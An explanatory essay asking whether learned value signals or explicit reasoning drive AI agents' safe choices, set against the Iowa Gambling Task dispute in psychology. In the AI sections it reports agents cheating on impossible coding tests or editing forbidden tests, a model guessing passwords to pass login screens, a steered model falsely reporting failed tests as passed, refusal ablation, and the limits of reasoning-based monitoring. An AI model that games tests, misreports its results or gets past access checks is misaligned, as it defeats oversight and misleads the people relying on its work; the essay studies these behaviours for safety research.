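# Do learned value signals or explicit reasoning drive safe choices in AI agents?

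## Two explanations of why an AI agent chooses safely

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs, edit files or operate a browser, and it keeps taking steps until its task ends. It makes a safe choice when it refuses a harmful request or decides against a harmful or forbidden action open to it. Observers can usually tell that an agent chose safely, but it is harder to establish why. The candidate explanations resemble two that psychologists have long contrasted in studying people, often with the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which players learn to avoid losing decks. People may avoid a bad option because past outcomes left them with a feeling that steers them away from it, or because they know it is bad.

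A coding agent is asked to write a function that returns true for prime numbers, but one of the tests it has to pass asserts that 7 is not prime. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) presents a benchmark of such tasks, made by altering the tests in existing tasks so that no honest solution can pass. The agent could add a line that returns false whenever the input is 7, or it could edit the test, which its instructions forbid. Suppose that after several failed submissions it instead reports that the test contradicts the specification.

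One explanation is that a value signal produced the report. A value signal is an internal state, learned from past outcomes or training, that marks an option or situation as good or bad and biases choice without needing to be stated. Perhaps training penalised tampering with tests, so the agent's value signal now marks tampering as bad. The other explanation is explicit reasoning, in which the agent uses facts, rules or consequences that it can state and apply to the case. The agent could have reasoned that 7 is prime, so any function that passes the tests must break the specification, and that the instructions rank the specification above the tests.

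Both explanations predict the same report, and their predictions differ only when the situation changes. Suppose the user adds that the function is a deliberately broken example for a debugging class, and that the tests are right. The reason against adding the extra line no longer applies, but the line still looks just like the cheating that training penalised. An agent that works by reasoning should now write the line, while one that works by a value signal may still avoid it. In other cases the reason still applies but the action looks different, as when an agent preparing a company's accounts can make two totals agree by overwriting one cell. An agent that reasons can apply the same rule here, but a value signal transfers only to the extent that the model's internal state treats the two situations alike.

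Real agents do respond to such changes, sometimes strongly. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by replacing loose instructions with strict ones. On a harder set, they gave agents an approved way to stop and flag the task for a human, and GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This looks like reasoning, since the agents had new rules to apply. But strict instructions may also shift a value signal, and the agents may have learned in training to value an approved exit, so these results fit either explanation.

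### How training makes an agent

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast amount of text. The pretrained model does little besides continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Early recipes used about 10,000 of these pairs, and the open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million.

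Reinforcement learning comes next. The model generates a response, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

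Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is a response (for an agent, its whole run of text and actions). $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and, in the first term, responses. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the response's score, which may come from a second model that has learned human preferences or from a mechanical check. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) uses the simplest check, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

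The second term penalises drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the drift:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence between the new model and the old one is zero when they agree exactly, and it grows as the new model favours responses to which the old one gave low probability. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the number $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the old model. The usual reason for this penalty, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a model trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward.

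In theory, the best solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the coding agent has only two possible responses, the cheat and the honest report, and is equally likely to give either at first. A grader that only runs the tests gives the cheat 1 and the report 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the cheat becomes $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely as the report, or about 88% against 12%. If the grader rewards the report instead, the percentages are reversed. The formula has no term for how the model arrives at a response.

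Reasoning models produce written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before the answer. Reinforcement learning can shape this text too, because it is part of $y$. According to Lambert, DeepSeek's developers began training their R1 model on more than 100,000 samples of reasoning, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Where a behaviour came from and what produces it now

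Training may have made an agent safe by rewarding safe behaviour, but that history doesn't explain what happens inside the agent when it meets the impossible test. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that the resulting agent need not value or pursue reward at all. Such a groove could equally be an aversion to tampering or a habit of checking what the instructions permit.

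GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, illustrates the second possibility. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), its developers first trained it to recall and reason over written safety policies, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards from a safety-aware judge model. Reward therefore shaped the model's reasoning as well as its refusals. Knowing that reward shaped a safe choice does not tell us whether a learned value signal or explicit reasoning drives that choice when the model makes it. More generally, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that reinforcement learning can favour several quite different motivations, because each leads to behaviour that scores well.

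Knowing how a behaviour arose in training may not reveal what drives it now. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (two configurations of one model) describes training tasks that opened on a login screen and supplied no valid credentials. Some of these tasks gave better scores to runs in which the model guessed common passwords. Anthropic then tested the model on other computer tasks that lacked this flaw in training, and it tried to guess credentials in every run, as did all the other production Claude models in the test. The origin of the guessing is fairly clear, but the model might guess because a login screen now triggers a learned value signal that favours getting past it, or because it reasons that whoever set the task must want it done. Anthropic also found that, early in reinforcement learning, most of the model's long coding runs contained written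 reasoning about a grader that the prompt had never mentioned, though it believes that most such reasoning does not lead to gaming the grader.

Reward is also normally absent once people are using the model. Players of the Iowa Gambling Task keep winning and losing as they make their choices, whereas an agent working for a customer ordinarily receives no score, and nothing updates its parameters after each decision. The agent may still reason about an imaginary grader, but then it is responding to a belief about reward rather than to actual reward.

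### Tools for looking inside

Because behaviour easily fits both explanations, researchers also examine and alter what happens inside models. As a model processes each token, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space of many dimensions, and many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using the activations at the first token of its written reasoning. Across four open models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A similar classifier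 that saw only the first token's text did little better than guessing, so the information was in the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a value signal by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations and observing how its behaviour changes. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and took the difference between the average activations of the two sets as a "task badness" direction. On one impossible coding task, the model Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. When they subtracted the direction at a strength of a quarter of the activations' overall size, it cheated in 39% and still recognised that the tests were impossible. At twice that strength it stopped cheating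 altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it kept reporting that failed tests had passed. Strong steering can damage a model's grasp of the facts, and a fall in cheating is then weak evidence about its values.

Ablation removes a component or direction from a model to see what stops working. For a direction of unit length $\hat{v}$, researchers replace the activations $h$ with $h-(h\cdot\hat{v})\,\hat{v}$, which leaves nothing along $\hat{v}$. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a direction that distinguished refused requests from answered ones, four reasoning models complied with more harmful requests. The models also typically lost 5 to 30% of their scores on harmless reasoning tests, so the intervention affected much more than refusal.

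In resampling, researchers regenerate a model's output many times from a fixed starting point, without changing its activations, to see how far that point determines the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of reasoning for each request and five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Suppose a request yields two chains, and every answer scores 0 after one chain and 1 after the other. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers to the request and zero within each chain, so the outcome depends on which chain the model happens to write.

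### Four possible answers

The simplest explanation based on value signals is that they drive the choice and the written reasoning mostly follows it. The early probe of Ri and colleagues fits this explanation, as does their finding that once a model has written about a fifth of its reasoning, the rest rarely changes whether it refuses. But a signal that appears early need not be a value signal. Activations that encode a plain fact, such as "this request concerns stolen credit cards", might predict refusal just as well as activations that mark the request as bad.

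The other explanation is that explicit reasoning drives the choice. In all four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, fixing the chain of reasoning made the outcome much less variable, which is hard to reconcile with the decision being fully made before the reasoning starts. Resampling cannot establish whether the chain affects the outcome through its argument or through some incidental feature of its wording.

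Safe choices may require both explicit reasoning and a learned value signal. Reasoning might establish what the situation is, while the value signal determines what the agent does about it. The steering result from *Breaking Bad* roughly fits this explanation, since moderate steering changed how much the model cheated while its recognition of the impossible tests stayed steady. This explanation is the easiest to accept and the hardest to refute, so it is useful only when someone specifies what reasoning does and what the value signal does.

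Another possible explanation is that neither learned value signals nor explicit reasoning matters much, and a surface pattern triggers the refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues found an example in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs). When its reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", it complied almost every time. When the reasoning opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", it always refused. The first opening treats the question as the model's own and the second treats it as a stranger's request, but that is a small difference to determine the whole decision. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that paraphrased requests draw similar refusals, which is evidence against a simple keyword trigger in the user's words. Both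 findings can hold because the first concerns the model's own text, not the user's request.

The right explanation may also vary with the model and the task. The refusal experiments tested fairly small open models on single requests, and a large agent several hours into a task could well work differently.

Which explanation is correct matters most where training gives no direct guidance. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that agents that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motives. An agent that relies on a learned value signal is at risk in situations that training never marked as bad. An agent that relies on explicit reasoning may recognise the new danger, but a false premise or a user's clever argument could mislead it.

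Which explanation is right also matters for oversight. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which works best if the writing contains whatever drives the choice. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that such monitoring misses reasoning that never appears in the text, so the written record could be incomplete even if explicit reasoning drives safe choices. Anthropic adds that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If value signals drive the choice, a monitor would have to read activations, and the early results there are useful but rough. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues could use the rise in task badness to separate Qwen's cheating runs from its honest ones with an AUROC of 0.77. But no fixed alarm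 level would have worked, because 73% of the runs that never cheated also reached, at some point, the level at which others did.

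## The human dispute over feeling and knowledge in the Iowa Gambling Task

The human dispute began with patients who could reason well but ran their lives badly. Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, survived an accident in 1848 in which an iron rod shot through the front of his skull. He seemed as intelligent as before, but he could no longer hold down a job and made risky financial decisions. More than a century later, a patient known as EVR lost part of the same region after a brain tumour. This region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, lies at the front of the brain, above the eye sockets. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) report in *The somatic marker hypothesis* that EVR scored normally or better on tests of memory, attention and social knowledge, yet chose unsuitable friends and business partners. EVR and similar patients also had difficulty expressing and feeling emotion. The neurologist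 Antonio Damasio proposed that these emotional difficulties caused their bad decisions.

Damasio's proposal became the somatic marker hypothesis. When a person considers an option, the brain revives the bodily state that went with similar options in the past. An unpleasant state discourages the choice and a pleasant one encourages it. These states, or markers, quickly eliminate many of the options, and the person then weighs the advantages and disadvantages of the rest, so the hypothesis gives both feeling and reasoning a role. The person may notice a marker as a gut feeling or be unaware of it. The brain can also simulate a bodily state without producing it, which Damasio called the "as-if" loop. A somatic marker is therefore a value signal that the hypothesis ties to real or simulated bodily states.

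### The four decks

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa built a card game to study the patients' difficulty in a laboratory. Players get $2,000 in play money and turn over cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins something, and some also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance. They learn from the instructions that some decks are worse than others and that they should avoid the worst.

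Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, set out the first ten cards of each deck, with all amounts in dollars:

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Total won | Total lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150, 300, 200, 250, 350 | 1,000 | 1,250 | −250 |
| B | 100 | 1,250 (ninth card) | 1,000 | 1,250 | −250 |
| C | 50 | 50, five times | 500 | 250 | +250 |
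| D | 50 | 250 (tenth card) | 500 | 250 | +250 |

Decks A and B lose 25 dollars a card on average, and decks C and D gain 25. Decks B and D each have only one loss in ten cards, while A and C each have five. But in deck C, each loss just cancels the win on the same card.

The bad decks look good at first. The first eight cards from deck B bring in 800 dollars, while the first eight from deck D bring in 400. The ninth card from deck B then leaves the player 350 dollars down. Until that card appears, a player who goes by experience has good reason to prefer deck B.

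### The 1997 experiment

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues compared ten healthy people with six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Electrodes recorded each player's skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and so roughly indicates emotional arousal. The most important measurement was the anticipatory response, recorded in the five seconds before each choice. The experimenters also stopped the game after the first 20 cards, and every ten cards from then on, to ask what the player knew and felt about the game.

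They used the answers to divide the game into four periods. In the pre-punishment period, players had not yet taken a loss. The pre-hunch period began around the tenth card, when players had taken losses but said they had no idea what was going on. By about card 50, players had reached the hunch period and suspected which decks were riskier, but they were not sure. The conceptual period began around card 80, when players could say which decks were bad and why.

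Healthy players began to show anticipatory responses to the bad decks in the pre-hunch period, and they began to prefer the good decks at about the same time. Three of the ten healthy players never reached the conceptual period but still played well. The patients never developed anticipatory responses, although an earlier Iowa study had found that such patients do respond to wins and losses after they happen. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

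Bechara's team concluded that nonconscious biases guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without such biases may not be enough for good choices. The first conclusion rests on results from the healthy players, and the second on results from the patients.

The original evidence about timing was weak. Critics later pointed out that the healthy players' early preference for the good decks fell short of statistical significance, and that their skin responses to good and bad decks did not differ significantly in any period. Ten players are too few for such a trend to be strong evidence.

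### What players could report

Open questions are a poor way to find out what someone knows, because a player may leave out a tentative idea or want to get back to the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, randomly assigned 40 undergraduates to two groups of 20. The first group answered the original open questions, and the second filled in a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with it for the rest of the game. They also estimated how much each deck paid per card, how many cards in ten brought a loss, and how large the average loss was.

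From the last three estimates the experimenters could calculate what a player ought to expect from a deck:

$$N = w-\frac{n}{10}\,\ell$$

Here $w$ is the win per card, $n$ is the number of losing cards in ten, and $\ell$ is the average size of a loss. Correct answers for deck B give $100-\tfrac{1}{10}\times 1250=-25$, and for deck D they give $50-\tfrac{1}{10}\times 250=25$. A player who misremembers deck B's loss as 900 dollars still gets 10, well below deck D's 25, so rough memories are enough to choose well.

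Maia and McClelland separated three levels of knowledge. At Level 0, the player can report nothing that favours one of the best decks. At Level 1, the player can name a best deck but can't support the preference with facts about the decks. At Level 2, the player can do both. They also redefined the best decks, for each player and each card, as the two with the highest average result that player had seen so far. By this standard, someone who is 800 dollars up on deck B is choosing sensibly when they take another card from it, even though the designers know that the ninth card carries a large loss.

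From the first set of questions onwards, most players knew one of the best decks by every measure. More players reported the right strategy than followed it. Nearly everyone who chose well at a given point could report facts that would justify the choice. One of the few exceptions was a player who drew cards at random. Another chose well at three of the question points. The numbers she gave favored other decks, but her comments on the decks included adequate reasons for her choices.

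The group given the open questions reproduced the significant results of the 1997 experiment, playing well in the hunch and conceptual periods. Probably, then, the questionnaire had detected knowledge that the open questions missed, and the students were not unusually perceptive.

Maia and McClelland acknowledge that players' knowledge could be sufficient to explain their choices without having caused them. Players may have worked out their estimates only when asked, and the same memories could have produced both the answers and the choices, with no conscious reasoning in between. They conclude only that nonconscious markers aren't needed to explain how healthy people play this game. They add that the game favours explicit reasoning, since players set their own pace and see every outcome as a number. Faster or vaguer decisions could work differently.

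They had two explanations for the skin responses. Players might have reacted emotionally to what they already knew about a deck. Or the responses might have tracked uncertainty, because results from the bad decks also vary more from card to card. Tomb and colleagues had tested this in 2002 by changing the payoffs so that the good decks varied most. Players then showed larger responses before drawing from the good decks, which they clearly preferred. Damasio's group replied that these responses reflected positive markers. That is possible, but skin conductance rises with both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The player would need some further bodily signal to know whether to approach or avoid the deck, and Damasio's group had not found one.

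### The reply and the rejoinder

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005 with *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. They argued that the hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, not how much the person consciously knows. A player can be aware of a gut feeling without knowing anything about the payoffs, or know the payoffs and feel nothing. The main evidence had always come from the patients, some of whom knew which decks were bad and still chose badly.

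Their best argument was that if conscious knowledge produces the skin responses, the patients who understand the decks should show them, but they don't. Bechara and colleagues also used Maia and McClelland's main result to support the hypothesis. Healthy players had known the right strategy more reliably than they followed it, so Bechara and colleagues argued that something must come between knowing and doing, and that it could be emotion.

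Maia and McClelland (2005) explained the gap between knowing and doing more simply. They argued that a player who isn't certain of the payoffs has to keep trying the other decks to learn more, and that this exploration looks like failure to act on knowledge. They also counted again how many of their players knew which decks were good, this time using the designers' labels, so that they could compare the results fairly with the skin responses measured in 1997. By card 50, at least 80% of the players knew on every measure that the 50-dollar decks were the good ones. There was no significant evidence of larger skin responses to the bad decks before card 50, so knowledge came early enough to have produced the responses.

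The 2004 paper had already suggested that brain damage in the patients without skin responses might block the routes by which knowledge affects both behaviour and the body. That would explain why the responses were missing without assuming that they cause good choices. This is a reasonable alternative, though nobody had yet shown which routes were blocked.

Maia and McClelland have a much stronger case on timing. Bechara and colleagues barely defended the original claim and mostly argued that the hypothesis didn't depend on it. Damasio had indeed published the hypothesis before the 1997 experiment and had always allowed for conscious markers. But if the hypothesis doesn't require early nonconscious guidance, the healthy players' results no longer do much to support it, and most of the evidence for it has to come from the patients.

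### Why the patients chose badly

The Iowa group had described the patients as short-sighted, attracted by the immediate 100 dollars and insensitive to later losses. Maia and McClelland point out that this doesn't fit the rules of the game, because each loss comes with the card that causes it. Even a player who cares only about the next card should therefore avoid the bad decks.

They proposed instead that the patients have trouble with reversal learning, which means dropping a response that was once rewarded but no longer is. Players learn to choose decks A and B because the early cards are good, and are then punished for it. Rolls and colleagues (1994) used a much simpler task, in which patients with damage in the same part of the frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the experimenters swapped the rules, patients could say that the rules had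 changed but kept responding as before. Fellows and Farah later reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex then played about as well as healthy people.

The results with the reordered decks are hard to explain under the hypothesis. These decks have the same long-run payoffs, so a patient without somatic markers should have struggled with them too. Bechara and colleagues answered that reversal itself requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They also noted that the patients, like healthy players, leave a bad deck after losing money, but return to it sooner and more often. An analysis of the patients' choices suggested that the most recent outcome influenced them more than the whole history of outcomes.

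Maia and McClelland allow that markers might have this smaller role, but see no need for them. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper brain region, and damage to the connected parts of the striatum also impairs reversal learning. A signal could take that route and guide action without involving the rest of the body. Researchers had already found that one part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, controls bodily reactions while another controls learned actions. If the prefrontal cortex is similarly divided, a large injury could destroy both functions, and the missing skin responses would be a side effect.

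That alternative removes the body from the explanation without replacing it with explicit reasoning. A learned signal that runs from the prefrontal cortex to the striatum and stops a response that is no longer rewarded would still be a value signal. The patients of Rolls and colleagues could state the relevant fact, but knowing it did not control what they did. Evidence against somatic markers is therefore not automatically evidence for reasoning. Both sides agree that reasoning matters to some extent, because damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region important for working memory, also impairs performance on the task.

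### Measuring knowledge and arousal together

Neither experiment could settle whether feeling or knowledge comes first. The 1997 study recorded skin conductance but relied on open questions, while Maia and McClelland asked better questions but didn't record skin conductance. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, combined the two methods with 32 people, mostly postgraduates, who played for real money. Half answered the open questions and half the detailed questionnaire. The computer made everyone wait five seconds before each choice to give the anticipatory response time to appear.

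Most players had enough knowledge to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before then, their anticipatory responses did not differ between good and bad decks. This reverses the order the 1997 paper proposed, although a null result from 32 people cannot rule out a small early difference.

Before players showed any knowledge of the decks, only those who later acquired it responded more strongly to losses from the bad decks than to losses from the good ones. This reaction may help a player learn which decks to avoid, in which case feeling contributes to knowledge without directly steering each choice. Alternatively, attentive players may simply react more and learn more.

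Some of the studies that Fernie and Tunney review offer more support for a separate signal. Persaud and colleagues had players bet on their own choices, assuming that people bet more when they know they have chosen well. Detailed questions led players to bet well earlier, but not to prefer the good decks earlier or play better overall. If conscious knowledge drove the choices, earlier knowledge ought to have improved them. Guillaume and colleagues found that better players tended to have more accurate knowledge and also a larger difference in anticipatory responses between the decks, but that knowledge and this difference were unrelated. Two separate influences would produce roughly this pattern. However, the researchers asked about knowledge only at the end of the game, so they could not tell when it had developed.

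### Frequent wins

Both sides had sorted the cards into good decks and bad decks. Chiu and colleagues went back to the 2004 data and counted draws from each deck separately. Both groups in this table are Maia and McClelland's own students:

| Deck | Net result of ten cards (dollars) | Cards in ten with a net loss | Average draws, original questions | Average draws, detailed questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
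| A | −250 | 5 | 14.40 | 14.50 |
| B | −250 | 1 | 27.00 | 21.95 |
| C | +250 | 0 | 30.65 | 30.95 |
| D | +250 | 1 | 27.95 | 32.60 |

Decks A and B are equally bad in the long run, but players took far more cards from B. In the group with the original questions, the number of cards taken from B did not differ significantly from the number taken from C or D. This suggests that players mainly avoid decks that often leave them worse off, and pay less attention to the long-run total. That would explain why people like deck B, which wins nine times in ten. In an earlier review of 86 studies, 58 fitted this explanation.

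This is a problem for both sides, because a somatic marker that sums up past outcomes should steer a player away from B as strongly as from A, and so should accurate knowledge of the average results. A signal that responds much more to how often losses happen than to their size would fit the draws, but so would a conscious rule of thumb such as "avoid the deck that keeps taking money back", so the counts alone can't show which one guided the players.

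Chiu and colleagues go further and describe the players as short-sighted and their strategies as ultimately loss-making, but their own table doesn't support this. The group with the original questions drew 58.60 cards from the good decks and 41.40 from the bad ones. At the decks' long-run averages, those draws earn $(58.60-41.40)\times 25 = 430$ dollars, and the questionnaire group's draws earn about 680. Random play would give 25 draws from each deck, so players strongly avoided A and were close to indifferent about B. Some of the draws from B must also have come early, when that deck still showed a net gain.

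The questionnaire may have changed how people played. Players who answered it took significantly fewer cards from deck B than from deck D, and the other group did not. Chiu and colleagues infer that the questions had alerted players to deck B's large loss. That is plausible, since estimating the average loss makes a player think about that large loss, which is easy to discount. But when Chiu and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference for any deck, so the evidence for this effect is weak.

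### Changing payoffs

The original decks confound initial learning, reversal, variability and the frequency of wins. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) used a cleaner game with two "money machines", each of which paid either +10 or −10. One machine won half the time throughout. The other won with probability 0.7 for the first 40 rounds and 0.3 after that, so its average payoff fell from +4 to −4, and players were not told when this happened. Players saw what both machines paid in every round, so they could learn about a machine without playing it and had little need to explore.

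Thirty-six people played each version of this game, first one with 100 rounds and then one with 200 rounds in which the payoffs switched twice. Players learned to choose the better machine before the first switch and adapted less completely after the payoffs changed. Their anticipatory skin conductance did not reliably predict good choices in either study. Even the basic emotional reaction was inconsistent, since losses produced larger responses than wins only in the shorter game.

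People can evidently learn and reverse a preference without a clear anticipatory signal in the skin. But 36 people may be too few to detect a small effect, and Wright and Rakow themselves call for very large samples. Few such tests exist, even though the hypothesis is famous. A 2019 meta-analysis began with 3,999 articles that mentioned the gambling task, but only 16 reported suitable studies of anticipatory skin responses in people without clinical conditions.

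### Differences between people and differences between choices

That meta-analysis found a small to moderate effect in favour of the hypothesis. However, most of its studies averaged each person's skin responses over the whole game and compared those averages with the number of good cards drawn. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, object that this comparison does not test the hypothesis, which is that a person's feeling just before a choice influences that choice. People who respond more on average may be more engaged in the task, and engaged people tend to play better.

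Inferring what happens within each person from differences between people is an example of the ecological fallacy. To avoid it, Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues model every card separately:

$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = b_{0i}+b_{1i}\,t+b_2\,\bar{s}_i+b_{3i}\,(s_{it}-\bar{s}_i)$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the probability that person $i$ takes card $t$ from a bad deck, $s_{it}$ is the person's skin response before that card, and $\bar{s}_i$ is their average response over the game. The coefficients $b_{0i}$ and $b_{1i}$ allow people to differ in their initial taste for risk and in how fast they learn. The coefficient $b_2$ captures the difference between people. The hypothesis is about $b_{3i}$, which captures what happens when a person's response rises above their own average.

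Their simulations of 80 imaginary players include cases in which $b_2$ is always −0.5, so that people with stronger average responses take fewer bad cards, while the average effect within a person is 0.3, 0 or −0.3. A response one unit above a person's own average multiplies the odds of a bad choice by $e^{0.3}\approx 1.35$ when the effect is 0.3, and by about 0.74 when it is −0.3. The same relation between people can therefore occur with opposite effects within them, and an analysis of averages can't show which effect is present.

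The sign that the hypothesis predicts for $b_{3i}$ is unclear. An alarm that works should make a bad choice less likely when it sounds, so $b_{3i}$ should be negative. But the classic Iowa finding is that players had a larger response before they took cards from the bad decks, which would make $b_{3i}$ positive. If that response was an alarm, it failed on those occasions. A defender of the hypothesis can say that successful alarms sound while the player is still considering a bad deck, just before the player turns to a good one. The standard method would miss these alarms because it assigns every response to the deck that the player finally chose.

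### Where the human question stands

The claim that feeling guides good choices in this game before people know anything useful is poorly supported. The original evidence was weak, better questions showed that players had useful knowledge early, and the experiment that measured both found no difference in anticipatory responses to good and bad decks before players had that knowledge. The claim that knowledge isn't always enough has better support, because some patients can state the right strategy but fail to follow it. Researchers still dispute why. These patients may lack a bodily marker, as Damasio proposed, but the results with reordered decks make it at least as likely that they have a more specific problem, which is that they fail to abandon a response that was once rewarded.

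Dunn and colleagues reached a similar verdict in their wider review. They found reasonable support for the brain regions Damasio had named, but thought the gambling task no longer offered strong evidence for the psychological part of the theory. In their view, players can work out the payoffs more easily than the task's designers assumed, the skin responses are ambiguous, and few studies show that feedback from the body causes better play. They also criticised the hypothesis as loosely specified. For example, if the brain can simulate a bodily state without producing it, through what Damasio called the as-if loop, then good play without a skin response doesn't refute the hypothesis, and it is hard to say what result would refute it.

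Several errors in this dispute could easily recur in other studies of choice. The 1997 team asked players a vague question and took silence as ignorance. Some critics came close to the opposite mistake of treating a player's good answer as the cause of the choice. The bad decks differed from the good ones in variability, early results and the size of their wins, so an apparent response to badness could have been a response to any of these differences. Grouping the decks into good and bad hid the popularity of deck B for years. Skin conductance, like a probe on a model's activations, shows only that a signal is present. To show that players use the signal, an experimenter would have to change it without changing what players know about the decks.

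## Which experiments could separate a value signal from explicit reasoning

The dispute over the Iowa Gambling Task was mostly about timing and what players could report. Experimenters can also remove one process to see whether good choices continue, or change what an outcome is worth to see whether the choice changes too. All four tests apply to AI agents as well as to people.

### Timing

If a value signal drives a choice, it should appear before any reasoning that supports the choice, whereas a choice driven by reasoning should stay undecided until the reasoning reaches the relevant facts. Timing can rule out a cause, because a signal that appears only after the decision cannot have caused it. Timing is much weaker evidence that an early signal is the cause.

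Even the order of brain activity and conscious intention is hard to establish. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to move whenever they liked and to use a spot moving round a clock to note when they felt the urge. A brain signal called the readiness potential began up to a second before the reported urge, and many commentators concluded that conscious intentions do not cause movements. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, describe two problems with the experiment. Trevena and Miller pointed out that Libet had compared the start of the brain activity with the average time of the urge. When they compared the start of both, using a brain signal specific to the moving hand, the urge tended to come first. Miller and colleagues later found that the readiness potential almost vanished when people moved without watching a clock, so Libet's procedure had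 probably produced much of it.

Both mistakes are easy to repeat with language models. For example, it would be unfair to compare the first token at which a probe can predict refusal with the average point at which the model states the refusal in its written reasoning.

An early prediction can also be correct while later reasoning still does the work. Anyone can see that 17 × 23 must end in 1 before a calculator has multiplied the numbers, but the calculator's answer still comes from the multiplication. Suppose that a model's reasoning concludes "this is fraud" for 95% of requests about stolen cards and 5% of harmless requests, and that the model refuses exactly when it reaches that conclusion. With equal numbers of each kind of request, a probe that reads only the topic will predict refusal correctly 95% of the time. Yet anyone who swapped the conclusion would reverse the choice every time.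 The probe measures $P(C\mid E)$, the probability of choice $C$ given the early state $E$. The causal question is about

$$P\big(C\mid E,\ \mathrm{do}(R)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(R)$ means that the experimenter sets the reasoning to $R$ instead of letting the model produce it. If this probability changes with $R$, the choice depends on the reasoning, however early a probe could predict it.

### Report

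If asked, an agent that chooses by explicit reasoning should be able to state the facts it used. An agent that chooses by a value signal may not be able to, but it could also have learned the right facts without using them. A good answer therefore fits both explanations, and a poor one favours the value signal only if the question was fair.

Newell and Shanks give four criteria for a fair test of awareness:

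- **Reliability:** things that don't affect the choice, such as a wish to look good, should not affect the answer.
- **Relevance:** the question should cover only information that bears on the choice.
- **Immediacy:** it should come during the choice, or soon enough afterwards to avoid forgetting.
- **Sensitivity:** the conditions should make recall as easy as possible, for instance by showing the cues that were present at the choice.

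After a coding agent declines to edit a test, researchers could question it fairly by asking before its next task, with the same files in view, and without hinting at the answer that safety training rewards.

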